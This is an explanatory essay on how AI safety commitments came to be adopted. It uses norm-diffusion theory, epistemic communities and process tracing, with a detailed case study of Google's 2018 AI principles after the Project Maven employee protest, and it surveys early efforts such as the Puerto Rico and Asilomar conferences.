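# How AI safety commitments came to be adopted, and the parts played by elite and non-elite actors

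## What a safety commitment is, and who counts as an elite actor

An AI safety commitment is a public undertaking by a developer or a state to do or refrain from something in order to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Since 2015, companies and governments have made many such commitments, from short lists of principles to statutes with fines. Most concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In July 2023, although no law required it, seven companies promised the White House that they would test new models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report publicly on the models' limits. Participants and scholars give different reasons why companies and governments make these commitments. Some credit scientists who warned of the dangers, some suspect public relations, and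 others point to protest or the fear of falling behind another country.

People also disagree about what "safety" covers. The obvious definition is a broad one that includes any work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that researchers and organisations in the field often think and talk in ways that do not fit this definition. For a history of commitments, it still works better than a narrow one because the commitments cover a wide range of subjects. The White House list included biological weapons and cyberattacks alongside bias, privacy and the protection of children.

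### Five forms of commitment

General principles are the least binding kind of safety commitment. When a company or a group of researchers declares a principle, such as that AI should be safe or should benefit everyone, nobody can say with confidence what conduct would break the promise.

A voluntary pledge is a promise to take stated actions, usually made to a government. Examples include the White House commitments of 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that there is no penalty for ignoring a pledge and often nobody is assigned to check compliance. A company can sign and then do half of what it promised, or do it in a way that no outsider can verify.

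A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Whether a framework binds the developer more than a pledge would is arguable. A clear threshold makes a breach easier to spot, but the developer sets the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it and can change it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) complains more generally that, under voluntary commitments, the laboratories define safety, grade themselves and interpret the grades.

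Some codes of practice are linked to a law. A company may decline to sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, but signing gives it a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Other codes, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and Canada's code for generative AI, are purely voluntary. A statute such as the AI Act binds companies whether they agree to it or not.

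Voluntary pledges can outlast binding rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put mandatory requirements on developers, but his successor revoked it. Nobody formally withdrew the voluntary pledges Biden's White House had collected.

Adoption means signing, publishing or enacting a commitment, and implementation means carrying it out. Companies can adopt far more than they implement. Wang and colleagues turned the White House pledge into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that eventually signed, using what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public document, so some companies may have done more than they published. Adoption and implementation also need separate explanations. For example, a chief executive may sign to please a president, but whether the company then changes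 anything may depend on the security team's budget.

### Elite and non-elite actors

An elite actor is a person or body with authority over a particular decision, or with direct access to those who have it. Chief executives, ministers, major funders and the scientists they consult usually qualify. Most employees do not, and neither do campaigners, unions, the public or the contract workers who label training data.

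Income and fame do not determine who counts as an elite actor. An engineer at a frontier developer may earn more than the minister who regulates her employer and still learn of a new safety policy from the company's blog, while a professor on an ordinary salary may be able to influence that minister. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a likely example of such a professor. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper about a large machine-learning conference, thanks him in its acknowledgements for a special role in connecting research with policy. This is weak evidence, and it cannot show that he swayed any given decision.

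In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) uses a narrower definition. He studies an "AI executive elite" defined by decision-making authority, and treats the influence of scientists and journalists as a different form of power. That definition suits a study of how executives talk, but it would be a poor fit for a history of commitments, where an adviser may matter as much as the person who signs. In 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, he found a wide spread of attitudes to technology among these leaders, which is a reason not to treat the elite as having one view.

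The line between elite and non-elite actors is hard to draw because access comes in degrees. A union that gets one consultation meeting has some access, but far less than the scientist who drafts the minister's briefing. Access also changes over time. Successful campaigners tend to gain it, so a historian who classifies people by where they ended up will count successful outsiders as insiders, and elites will seem to have done everything. It is safer to classify people by the position they held before the decision process began.

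People without access to a decision can still have power over it. Engineers, for example, can force a decision by threatening to resign together, even if nobody consulted them. They still count as non-elite under this definition, and they should. If everyone who could force a decision counted as elite, the claim that only elites matter would be true by definition.

### How a norm spreads

Much of the vocabulary for explaining adoption comes from two 1990s theories of international relations, neither of which is about AI.

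Norms are shared expectations about how a certain kind of actor ought to behave. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a life cycle of norms that begins with emergence, when norm entrepreneurs, people who try to persuade others to accept a new norm, name a problem and make it vivid. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant did this after he saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the Red Cross, and he and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. New norms always compete with old ones, and entrepreneurs sometimes have to violate the old ones, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows.

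If entrepreneurs win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows. Other states then adopt it with little or no pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, want to fit in, or want other governments to think well of them. The final stage is internalisation, when people stop arguing about the norm, just as few now debate whether women should vote.

Votes for women are also the best-documented case. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to grant them, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, some without any such pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink put the usual tipping point at about a third of all states, but say it also matters which states. France and Britain made landmines, so their support for the ban in 1997 mattered more than that of a country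 that had never owned any. Many norms never reach that point, and a cascade can also reverse. Aid donors endorsed shared principles for effective aid but barely changed their practice, and the norm decayed.

Finnemore and Sikkink keep a norm separate from the behaviour it is supposed to explain by looking for evidence of the norm in how actors justify what they do. When the United States explained at length why it still needed landmines in Korea, it showed that it recognised an expectation against using them. One can apply the same test to a developer that releases a model without a safety report by checking whether it tries to excuse the omission.

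The one-third figure does not transfer to AI companies. It describes a regularity among states that Finnemore and Sikkink admit they have no theory to explain, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. The idea of critical members transfers better, because a norm of cautious release achieves little if one leading developer does not adopt it. The White House pledge looks like a small norm cascade, with seven signatories in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple a year after the first group. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories tended to score higher, as one would expect if later ones mostly wanted to belong. But some signatories largely do not develop models, and their low scores may only mean that the pledge fitted them badly.

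### Experts and uncertainty

The other theory concerns epistemic communities, networks of recognised experts who advise policymakers on a problem. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, writes that members of such a community share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy project.

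Experts gain influence when governments are uncertain. Haas argues that governments may not know their own interests on an unfamiliar technical problem, especially after a crisis has upset their routines, though political scientists often assume they do. Governments then turn to experts, who supply the facts and an interpretation of how the problem works, who stands to lose, and which options are hopeless. Haas does not claim that this advice is correct. The experts' influence lasts if they then take posts in the agencies that deal with the problem.

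He also distinguishes these communities from interest groups, and an article on whaling in the same issue illustrates the difference. Whale biologists, whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners all lobbied over the same animals. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. This test is hard to apply to AI because many safety researchers are paid by the developers.

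Even so, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an epistemic community built through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they also note how much influence this small group has over policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is the kind of document Haas would have looked for. In it, researchers from many countries set out what they agree on and tell policymakers that they need scientists' help.

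An epistemic community does not have to be united. Adler (1992) found in *The emergence of cooperation* that the American experts behind nuclear arms control were several factions held together by common rivals, so quarrels among AI researchers do not rule the theory out. Selection bias is a more serious worry. Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases, and someone who studies only scientists will tend to find that scientists mattered.

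### Four explanations of adoption

The argument that experts persuaded governments rests on the premise that a minister who had never thought about advanced AI had no settled position, so whoever explained the problem had a large influence on the policy. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) credits the AI safety community with influencing both the series of AI summits and the founding of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. It attributes this success to practical proposals that fitted into existing regulation. If this explanation is right, the ideas in a commitment should appear in experts' papers before any official uses them, decision-makers' views should shift after they meet the experts, and governments without such advisers should act later or differently. Haas recommends the last comparison. He also warns that leaders sometimes consult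 experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame, in which case the decision will predate the advice.

But companies may have made these commitments out of commercial interest. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists their incentives for safety research: a good reputation attracts staff and customers, regulators may demand the work, and some of it improves the product. A public pledge may also prevent or shape legislation, and if rivals sign it too, a cautious company doesn't bear the expense alone. An executive can sincerely fear the technology and still sign only what competition allows. If commercial interest drove the commitments, we would expect companies to promise what they already do, sign when legislation threatens, lobby for rules that burden rivals more, and retreat once a competitor loosens its own standards. The July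 2023 pledge partly fits this account, since it covered only models more powerful than any then released and so affected no existing product. But a scientist worried about future models might have asked for the same scope.

Those who stress outside pressure can reply that the warnings and commercial incentives had existed for years, but that doing nothing became more damaging to the company once staff threatened to leave, campaigners embarrassed it and voters began to notice. The suffrage record supports them, at least for early adopters. If they are right, a petition, protest or resignation should come shortly before the decision, the decision-maker should have refused the demand before, and the concession should resemble what was demanded. Companies with quiet workforces should hold out longer. Official statements are a poor guide to whether pressure worked because executives seldom admit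 that they gave way. Discourse analysis, the systematic study of how texts define a problem and who may speak on it, can help to show whom such statements leave out.

Events and rivalry between states might have forced a response no matter who was advising or protesting. An accident or a startling product makes inaction look negligent, and a government that sees another host a summit wants one of its own. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that states unsure of their standing take up new norms most eagerly. If this explanation is right, countries with very different experts and campaigners should adopt commitments in a burst soon after an event, and their officials should cite one another's moves. Commitments should also weaken when rivalry begins to reward speed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that researchers had predicted some prominent recent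 incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone did not prevent them. If so, expert knowledge was not enough by itself either.

The explanations can combine, and probably usually do. For example, a shock might lead a minister to ask for advice, experts might draw up a list, companies might cut it to what they will accept, and a petition might determine the week of the announcement. Finnemore and Sikkink do not treat norms and self-interest as opposites, since activists also act strategically. It helps to ask separately why a commitment was made, why it was made at that time and why it took that form, because the answers may differ. Much of the evidence will fit several explanations. A chief executive who announces that he has listened to the scientists may have done so, or may be protecting the company's reputation. Process tracing is a method that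 tests explanations of a single case against evidence about each step between cause and outcome. It gives more weight to evidence that only one explanation would predict, such as a dated draft containing a campaigner's wording.

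## Process tracing, and a worked case: Google's AI principles of 2018

Petitions often fail, and companies often change their policies for reasons unrelated to any petition, so a concession that follows a protest does not prove that the protest worked. Process tracing is meant for such cases. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, bases the method on diagnostic evidence, which helps to distinguish between competing explanations.

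The researcher first states a mechanism in more detail than "employee pressure changed the policy", which is too vague to test. A testable version is that employees learned of a contract, organised against it and made it damaging to keep, and that executives who had meant to continue then gave it up to stop the damage. If that happened, each step should have left traces, such as messages among staff, an early refusal by management, minutes of a meeting where executives worried about the protests, or a new policy that resembles what employees demanded. The researcher looks for those traces and then does the same, with equal effort, for every rival explanation, because much of the evidence will fit the rivals too.

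Collier suggests starting with a plain narrative or timeline. He also stresses description, because explaining a change in a company's policy requires knowing what the policy was before.

### Four tests

Some traces are more informative than others. Collier adapts four tests from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Stephen Van Evera and sorts them by whether passing is necessary for accepting an explanation, sufficient, both or neither.

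| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The explanation becomes a little more plausible | It becomes a little less plausible |
| Hoop | The explanation survives, unproven | The explanation fails |
| Smoking gun | The evidence confirms the explanation | The explanation is somewhat weaker but survives |
| Doubly decisive | The evidence confirms the explanation and eliminates its rivals | The explanation fails |

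Collier's running example is "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head. The stable dog did not bark that night, which suggests that it knew the visitor, but this is only a straw in the wind. Only a member of Straker's household could have put the opium that drugged the stable boy in his curry, so the chief suspect, an outsider called Simpson, fails a hoop test. The same object can serve for different tests, depending on what the researcher already knows. Straker had a surgical knife with him, which is a smoking gun for the theory that he meant to injure the horse if a knife like that is an extraordinary thing for a trainer to carry, but another straw in the wind if it is merely odd.

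Holmes concludes that the horse killed Straker with a kick after ruling out Simpson and suicide, because no single clue identifies the killer. Doubly decisive evidence is rare in social science too, and researchers usually have to build it up by elimination. But most people would not have thought to suspect the horse, and elimination works only if the right suspect is on the list.

Several explanations of a policy can be true together, a point Collier credits to the political scientist Sherry Zaks in a 2019 addendum. This matters a great deal in Google's case.

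### Bayes' rule

"Necessary" and "sufficient" are too strong for most historical evidence, which may be incomplete or wrong. Bayes' rule replaces them with degrees of confidence. If H is the explanation and E is the evidence, then

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

P(H), the prior, is the researcher's confidence in the explanation before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of finding the evidence if the explanation is true, and P(E | not H) is the probability of finding it if the explanation is false.

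The numbers in this example are illustrative. A historian thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a protest made a company drop a contract. She then finds a private memo in which an executive worries about losing staff. She thinks the chance of finding such a memo is 0.6 if the protest was the cause and 0.1 if it was not. The top line of the formula is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The bottom line adds to this the 0.6 chance that the protest was not the cause multiplied by 0.1, which gives 0.30. Dividing 0.24 by 0.30 raises her confidence to 0.8. It rises because she thinks the memo is six times as likely if the protest was the cause. If she had thought it equally likely either way, her confidence would have stayed at 0.4, however dramatic the memo's contents were.

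Suppose that she has no memo but obtains full minutes of the meeting that ended the contract. If the protest was the cause, she thinks the minutes would mention it with probability 0.95. If it was not, she puts the probability at 0.5, since executives talk about protests anyway. The minutes do not mention it. The probability of no mention is 0.05 if the explanation is true and 0.5 if it is false, so her confidence falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.30), or about 0.06. This is a numerical example of a hoop test. If the minutes had mentioned the protest, her confidence would have risen only to about 0.56.

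Several weak traces can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Ten articles that repeat one anonymous source count as one piece of evidence. Methodologists disagree about whether to assign numerical probabilities in real cases. Doing so exposes the researcher's assumptions, but it can also make guesses look like measurements. The public evidence on Google is too patchy for precise figures, but it is still useful to ask how likely each trace would be under the rival explanations.

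### The protest over Project Maven

The United States Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply artificial intelligence to the huge quantities of video its drones collect. Google won part of the work. Fang (2018) reported in *Google is quietly providing AI technology for drone strike targeting project* that routing the contract through ECS Federal, a Virginia staffing company, hid Google's role from the public.

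In late February 2018, someone shared information about the project on an internal Google mailing list. The public learned of it on 6 March, when the technology site Gizmodo published Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, which described the anger among employees. The article's sources asked not to be named because they did not have permission to speak.

Google's management at first stood by the deal. Diane Greene, the head of its cloud business, defended it at a companywide meeting, according to a *New York Times* extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. By 4 April, The New York Times reported, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.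 They also warned him that the project would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, in a passage reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

By mid-May the number of signatories had passed 4,000, and about a dozen employees had resigned, according to Common Dreams (2018). One had told Gizmodo that they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join the company. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, put the resignations at "dozens", but Gizmodo's own figure of "about a dozen" is safer. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* lists Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and concerns about diversity as motives, besides Maven, for some of them. Over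 the same period, more than 90 academics published a letter supporting the employees.

On Friday 1 June, Greene told staff at a weekly meeting that Google would not seek another contract for Maven when the existing one expired in 2019. Three people described her remarks to Gizmodo, and Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* quotes its report. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), she also said Google had pursued the contract when it was actively seeking military work.

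Google published its AI principles six days later. It listed seven objectives, including social benefit, avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and protecting privacy. It then listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
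- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

In the same post, the company promised to continue working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

### Employees, reputation or an existing plan

Employee pressure is the obvious explanation, but Google may instead have been protecting its reputation with customers and the public, or its executives may already have been planning such a policy.

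The last of these has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, executives had already decided to keep out of weapons work, and the protest merely coincided with the announcement. This version fails a hoop test. If they had already decided, Google would not have been looking for more military contracts, as Greene said it had been, and she would have had no reason to defend this one.

The weak version is that Google was already writing general principles for AI and that the protest affected only their timing and perhaps a few clauses. Some evidence supports this. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, Gennai co-authored the principles with a group of experts in 2017, before most employees had heard of Maven. A Stanford Law School biography of her gives the same year. Both sources date from after the event, and they are probably not independent, since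 speakers usually supply their own biographies. Android Police (2018) also presented the principles as an answer to questions that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had asked in the 2017 founders' letter of Alphabet, Google's parent company. But asking questions about AI did not commit Google to giving up weapons contracts.

An earlier draft would explain why so much of the document covers subjects like privacy and scientific excellence, which have little to do with drones. But nine weeks passed between the employees' letter and the principles, easily enough time to write a few pages from scratch. A copy of the 2017 text would settle most of this. The employees deserve less credit if it already excluded weapons; otherwise, they are the most likely reason for the exclusion.

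Employee pressure and reputational concern are much harder to separate. Greene's remark about the backlash comes close to a smoking gun for the claim that protest of some kind mattered. If she had dropped Maven because it was unprofitable, it would have been strange to tell her staff that the protest had hurt the company. She may have wanted them to feel heard, but it was still awkward to admit. The remark also rests on a single set of sources, although many outlets repeated it. It doesn't show whether employees or reputation mattered more, because "backlash" covers both angry staff and bad press. Google would have had figures on customers and recruitment. Evidence of lost customers would favour the reputational explanation, while evidence of failed recruitment would favour employee pressure.

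The order of events suggests that the two explanations belong together. Google's role in Maven could not hurt its reputation while almost no outsiders knew about it, and the ECS Federal arrangement had kept it hidden. The story became public through unauthorized sources a week after employees began discussing it on a mailing list. The academics then wrote explicitly in support of the employees, whose own letter appealed to concern for Google's brand. It looks as though the staff caused most of the reputational damage and executives responded to it. Journalists might eventually have found the contract another way, but the story would have been much smaller without the letter's thousands of signatures.

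The outcome also resembles a bargain. The employees asked Google to cancel the contract, and Google let it run out. They also asked for a ban on warfare technology that would extend to contractors, but Google's exclusion covers only technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" and does not mention contractors. This wording might not have ruled out Maven, because Google had described the project as non-offensive, and the Center for Public Integrity reported that the software helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets but did not select the targets itself.

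Collier also recommends looking for side effects outside the main chain of events. In "Silver Blaze", some sheep near the stable had gone lame because Straker had practised on them. The equivalent here may be Google's withdrawal in October 2018 from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract, as recorded in *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020). If the protest had changed how executives judged the cost of military work, we would expect them to act differently over other contracts too. The withdrawal is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, since companies also drop bids they expect to lose.

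Employees probably brought about the decision not to renew Maven and determined when Google published its principles. They are also the most plausible source of the weapons exclusion. Much of the rest of the principles may have come from work already under way. Nearly all of these employees were non-elite actors. They could force executives to respond, but the executives decided how the principles were worded.

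### Why the employees had leverage

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the scarcity of AI specialists gave them unusual bargaining power, which helps explain why a company as powerful as Google gave way. In the definition he uses, bargaining power depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing a deal and how well it can bear the deadlock. An AI researcher who resigned could easily find another well-paid job, while the employer struggled to find a replacement. People with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers should vote with their feet because there were not enough of them. His statement is better evidence than a campaigner's would be, since he was one of the employers who stood to lose.

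The workers had other advantages besides scarcity. Belfield notes that Google depends on the public using its services, which makes it more sensitive to bad publicity than Palantir, a data company that relies on a few large clients. Tech workers were also good at attracting press attention, and some seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers in general. But few tech workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say in public, even after they left.

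The Maven record supports part of this argument. The signatories warned Pichai about recruitment, and one employee who resigned had stopped recommending Google as an employer. But this shows only that employees believed the threat would work. A memo in which an executive worried about hiring would be much stronger evidence. The number of people who were hard to replace is also uncertain. Estimates of the world's AI talent at the time ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, and many of the 4,000 signatories may not have been AI specialists.

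Belfield also suggests, in an appendix, that AI workers could act as veto players, whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. That seems too strong for Maven, because Google signed the contract without its workers' agreement and kept it until it expired.

He did not assume that the leverage would last. Universities were training more specialists, governments were paying for some of the places, and a larger workforce might share fewer values than a small group who had all attended the same conferences. He thought it was a key open question whether demand would grow faster than supply. Some employees also had doubts. Two who opposed Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine in 2018 complained that fighting one project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

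### The pledge disappears

Google removed the exclusion of weapons and surveillance from its principles on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it. The 2018 post now has a short note at the top saying that there have been "updates". Senator Markey's office complained in a letter to Google that the announcement of the new principles did not mention the removal.

In that announcement, Google (2025) committed to assessing whether the benefits of each piece of work substantially outweigh its potential risks. It had already promised in 2018 to weigh benefits against risks in general, but had ruled out building weapons whatever the benefits. The revision removed that exception. It also made it much harder to catch Google breaking its word, because only Google judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

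The protest's effects had probably begun to fade well before then. In November 2021 *Wired* ran the headline "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Google has since allowed the Pentagon to use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, although hundreds of employees objected.

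The article gives several reasons for the employees' weaker position. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the magazine that layoffs and cost-cutting had made it harder to organise. She also said that after Maven the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. If she is right, Google removed the channel through which the protest began. Executives had also become less tolerant of dissent. Fortune (2024) reported that after protests in several offices, Pichai told staff not to use the company as a personal platform.

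Other changes had nothing to do with employees. By 2026 several competitors had accepted similar terms from the Pentagon, so Google no longer stood out by agreeing. Refusing had also become dangerous, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company turned those terms down. Employees with as much influence as in 2018 might still have failed to preserve the pledge under these incentives, so its removal does not by itself prove that they had lost influence.

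Either way, the original promise did not last on its own. Employees had made military work difficult for Google, and executives wrote a rule that reflected the pressure they faced at the time. No outside body enforced the rule, and Google was its only signatory. Once the pressure eased or the rewards of military work grew, the company could change the rule by editing a web page. To keep such a pledge in place, employees would have needed lasting leverage or a way to stop executives from revoking it alone.

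### Limits of the method

Most of the decisive records are private. Greene's explanation is public only because people at the meeting repeated it to a reporter, and the discussions that led to her decision may never become public. This limits what a historian can conclude from silence. In the earlier example, full minutes with no mention of the protest cut the historian's confidence from 0.4 to about 0.06. If she had to rely on leaks instead, and a discussion of the protest had only a one in five chance of leaking, hearing nothing would lower her confidence only to 0.375. The closure of internal mailing lists also deprives future historians of the messages that staff would have written there.

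People's memories are an unreliable substitute. Even without lying, former protesters have a reason to remember their protest as decisive, and executives have a reason to remember that they were already working on the problem. Accounts from the time are usually more reliable than later ones, and an admission that embarrasses the speaker is more reliable than a statement that flatters him. By these standards, Greene's remark deserves more weight than a biography Google wrote afterwards.

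The hardest question is what Google would have done if nobody had protested. Collier treats such counterfactuals as a legitimate part of process tracing, but they depend on the researcher's background knowledge. Google was seeking military work in 2017, so it would probably have renewed the Maven contract. It is much less certain whether Google would have published principles anyway, and saying whether they would have excluded weapons is close to guesswork.

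The 2026 deal shows that a protest by Google's employees is not always enough, but it cannot show whether one was necessary in 2018. To find out, a researcher would want to compare Google with a company that had a similar contract and similar customers but whose employees did not protest. Palantir did military work, but it differed from Google in the respects that Belfield thinks gave Google's employees their power.

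## 2014 to 2022: Researchers, funders and founders write the first principles

Google wrote its 2018 AI principles under pressure from its own staff. Earlier documents came from a small circle of researchers, company founders and donors who feared machines more capable than people and started writing before governments took much interest. Several of the same people were involved at each step.

### The conditions of DeepMind's sale

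Demis Hassabis started the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, an Executive Functions interview, Hassabis and Legg bonded over a lecture in which Legg predicted that AI systems would be cleverer than humans by about 2030 and might begin to threaten them. The interview also says that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms ruled out military use and promised an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership. 9to5Google, citing a profile in The Economist's *1843 Magazine*, reports that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement giving an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI means a system with roughly human ability across most tasks.

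If the reports are right, the agreement was stricter than the published principles that followed, because a party to a contract can sue to enforce it. But Google now owned DeepMind, and neither company published the text. The public learned of the board only through a leak. In *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published three years after the sale, The Guardian was still trying to find out what had become of it.

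Most of what is known comes from people close to the founders, and the founders have a reason to remember selling their company on strict terms. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. A LessWrong *Book review* of the biography says that Suleyman pushed Google hardest for the board.

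Accounts of what followed are less flattering, and so more credible. From 2016 to 2019 Hassabis ran a secret campaign inside Google, "Project Mario", to obtain an independent safety board, which suggests that the first board had not worked. By 2021 the founders' talks on greater autonomy had failed. Invezz's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (2021) reports that Hassabis told staff to expect review by an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. The military condition probably covered only DeepMind's own technology, which would have left the rest of Google free to take on Project Maven.

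### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, brought AI researchers together with lawyers, economists and philosophers in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute supported the conference together with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of both organisations. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on jobs, on the law of self-driving cars and on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission.

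Five of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked for companies: DeepMind's three founders, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The programme lists no speaker or panellist from a government, a union or a campaign group. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Cambridge centre and attended the event, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the public also needed to be represented in the discussions and decisions, but he did not suggest how.

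The conference produced an open letter and a longer list of research priorities. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark say in *Research priorities* that they wrote the first draft of the list, and they thank Hassabis, Horvitz and others for feedback. The letter recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and sums up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It contains no request to stop, delay or disclose anything. Just over 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and thousands followed. The letter demanded little of its signatories, so people who disagreed about the danger of AI could sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists among the prominent signatories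 both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are misplaced.

The conference did bring in money. Ten days after it ended, the Cambridge centre announced that Elon Musk, who had spoken at the conference, was giving $10 million for research grants, most of it for technical work. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015) describes him as already one of the centre's advisers, so the conference more likely gave him something to fund than persuaded him of the cause. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000. That July the institute chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to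 Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave a further $5.5 million to launch a centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, the first of the three drafters.

### The Partnership on AI and the Asilomar principles

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. The companies paid for it, and Horvitz and Suleyman, both from the Puerto Rico committee, were its first co-chairs. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) lists Horvitz as its chair emeritus. Members endorsed a short set of tenets and worked on recommendations for good practice, which no member had to follow. The founders offered non-profits half the seats on the board, but this gave the non-profits no authority over what the companies did.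 Belfield counted more than 90 member companies and non-profits by 2020. That year the digital-rights group Access Now resigned, complaining that it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes.

The Future of Life Institute held its second large conference in January 2017, at Asilomar, California. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted but does not mention who paid for the meeting. Staff collected proposals from existing reports, condensed them into a list and surveyed participants before they arrived. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes into several competing versions, and everyone voted on each version. The institute kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

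The principles went well beyond the 2015 letter. Among other things, they asked developers to cooperate so that none would cut corners on safety, called for strict controls on AI that can improve itself, and reserved superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. But the 90% rule let just over a tenth of the guests veto a principle, which favoured wording that nobody minded. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, said he was bothered by the principle against assuming any upper limit on future AI. He thought it implied an imminent danger and distracted from job losses and terrorism. Bill Hibbard, who had been in Puerto Rico, had the opposite complaint about the two clauses on transparency. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called them much too narrow, since they covered only the causes of harm and judicial decisions.

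Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who had helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting, told Gizmodo that the organisers wanted diverse participants but also a process grounded in AI developers' knowledge. Belfield says several thousand AI researchers signed the principles. That looks too high, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* at one point listed 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people as signatories. None of them took on a duty that anyone could check. California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018, in a resolution that was also non-binding.

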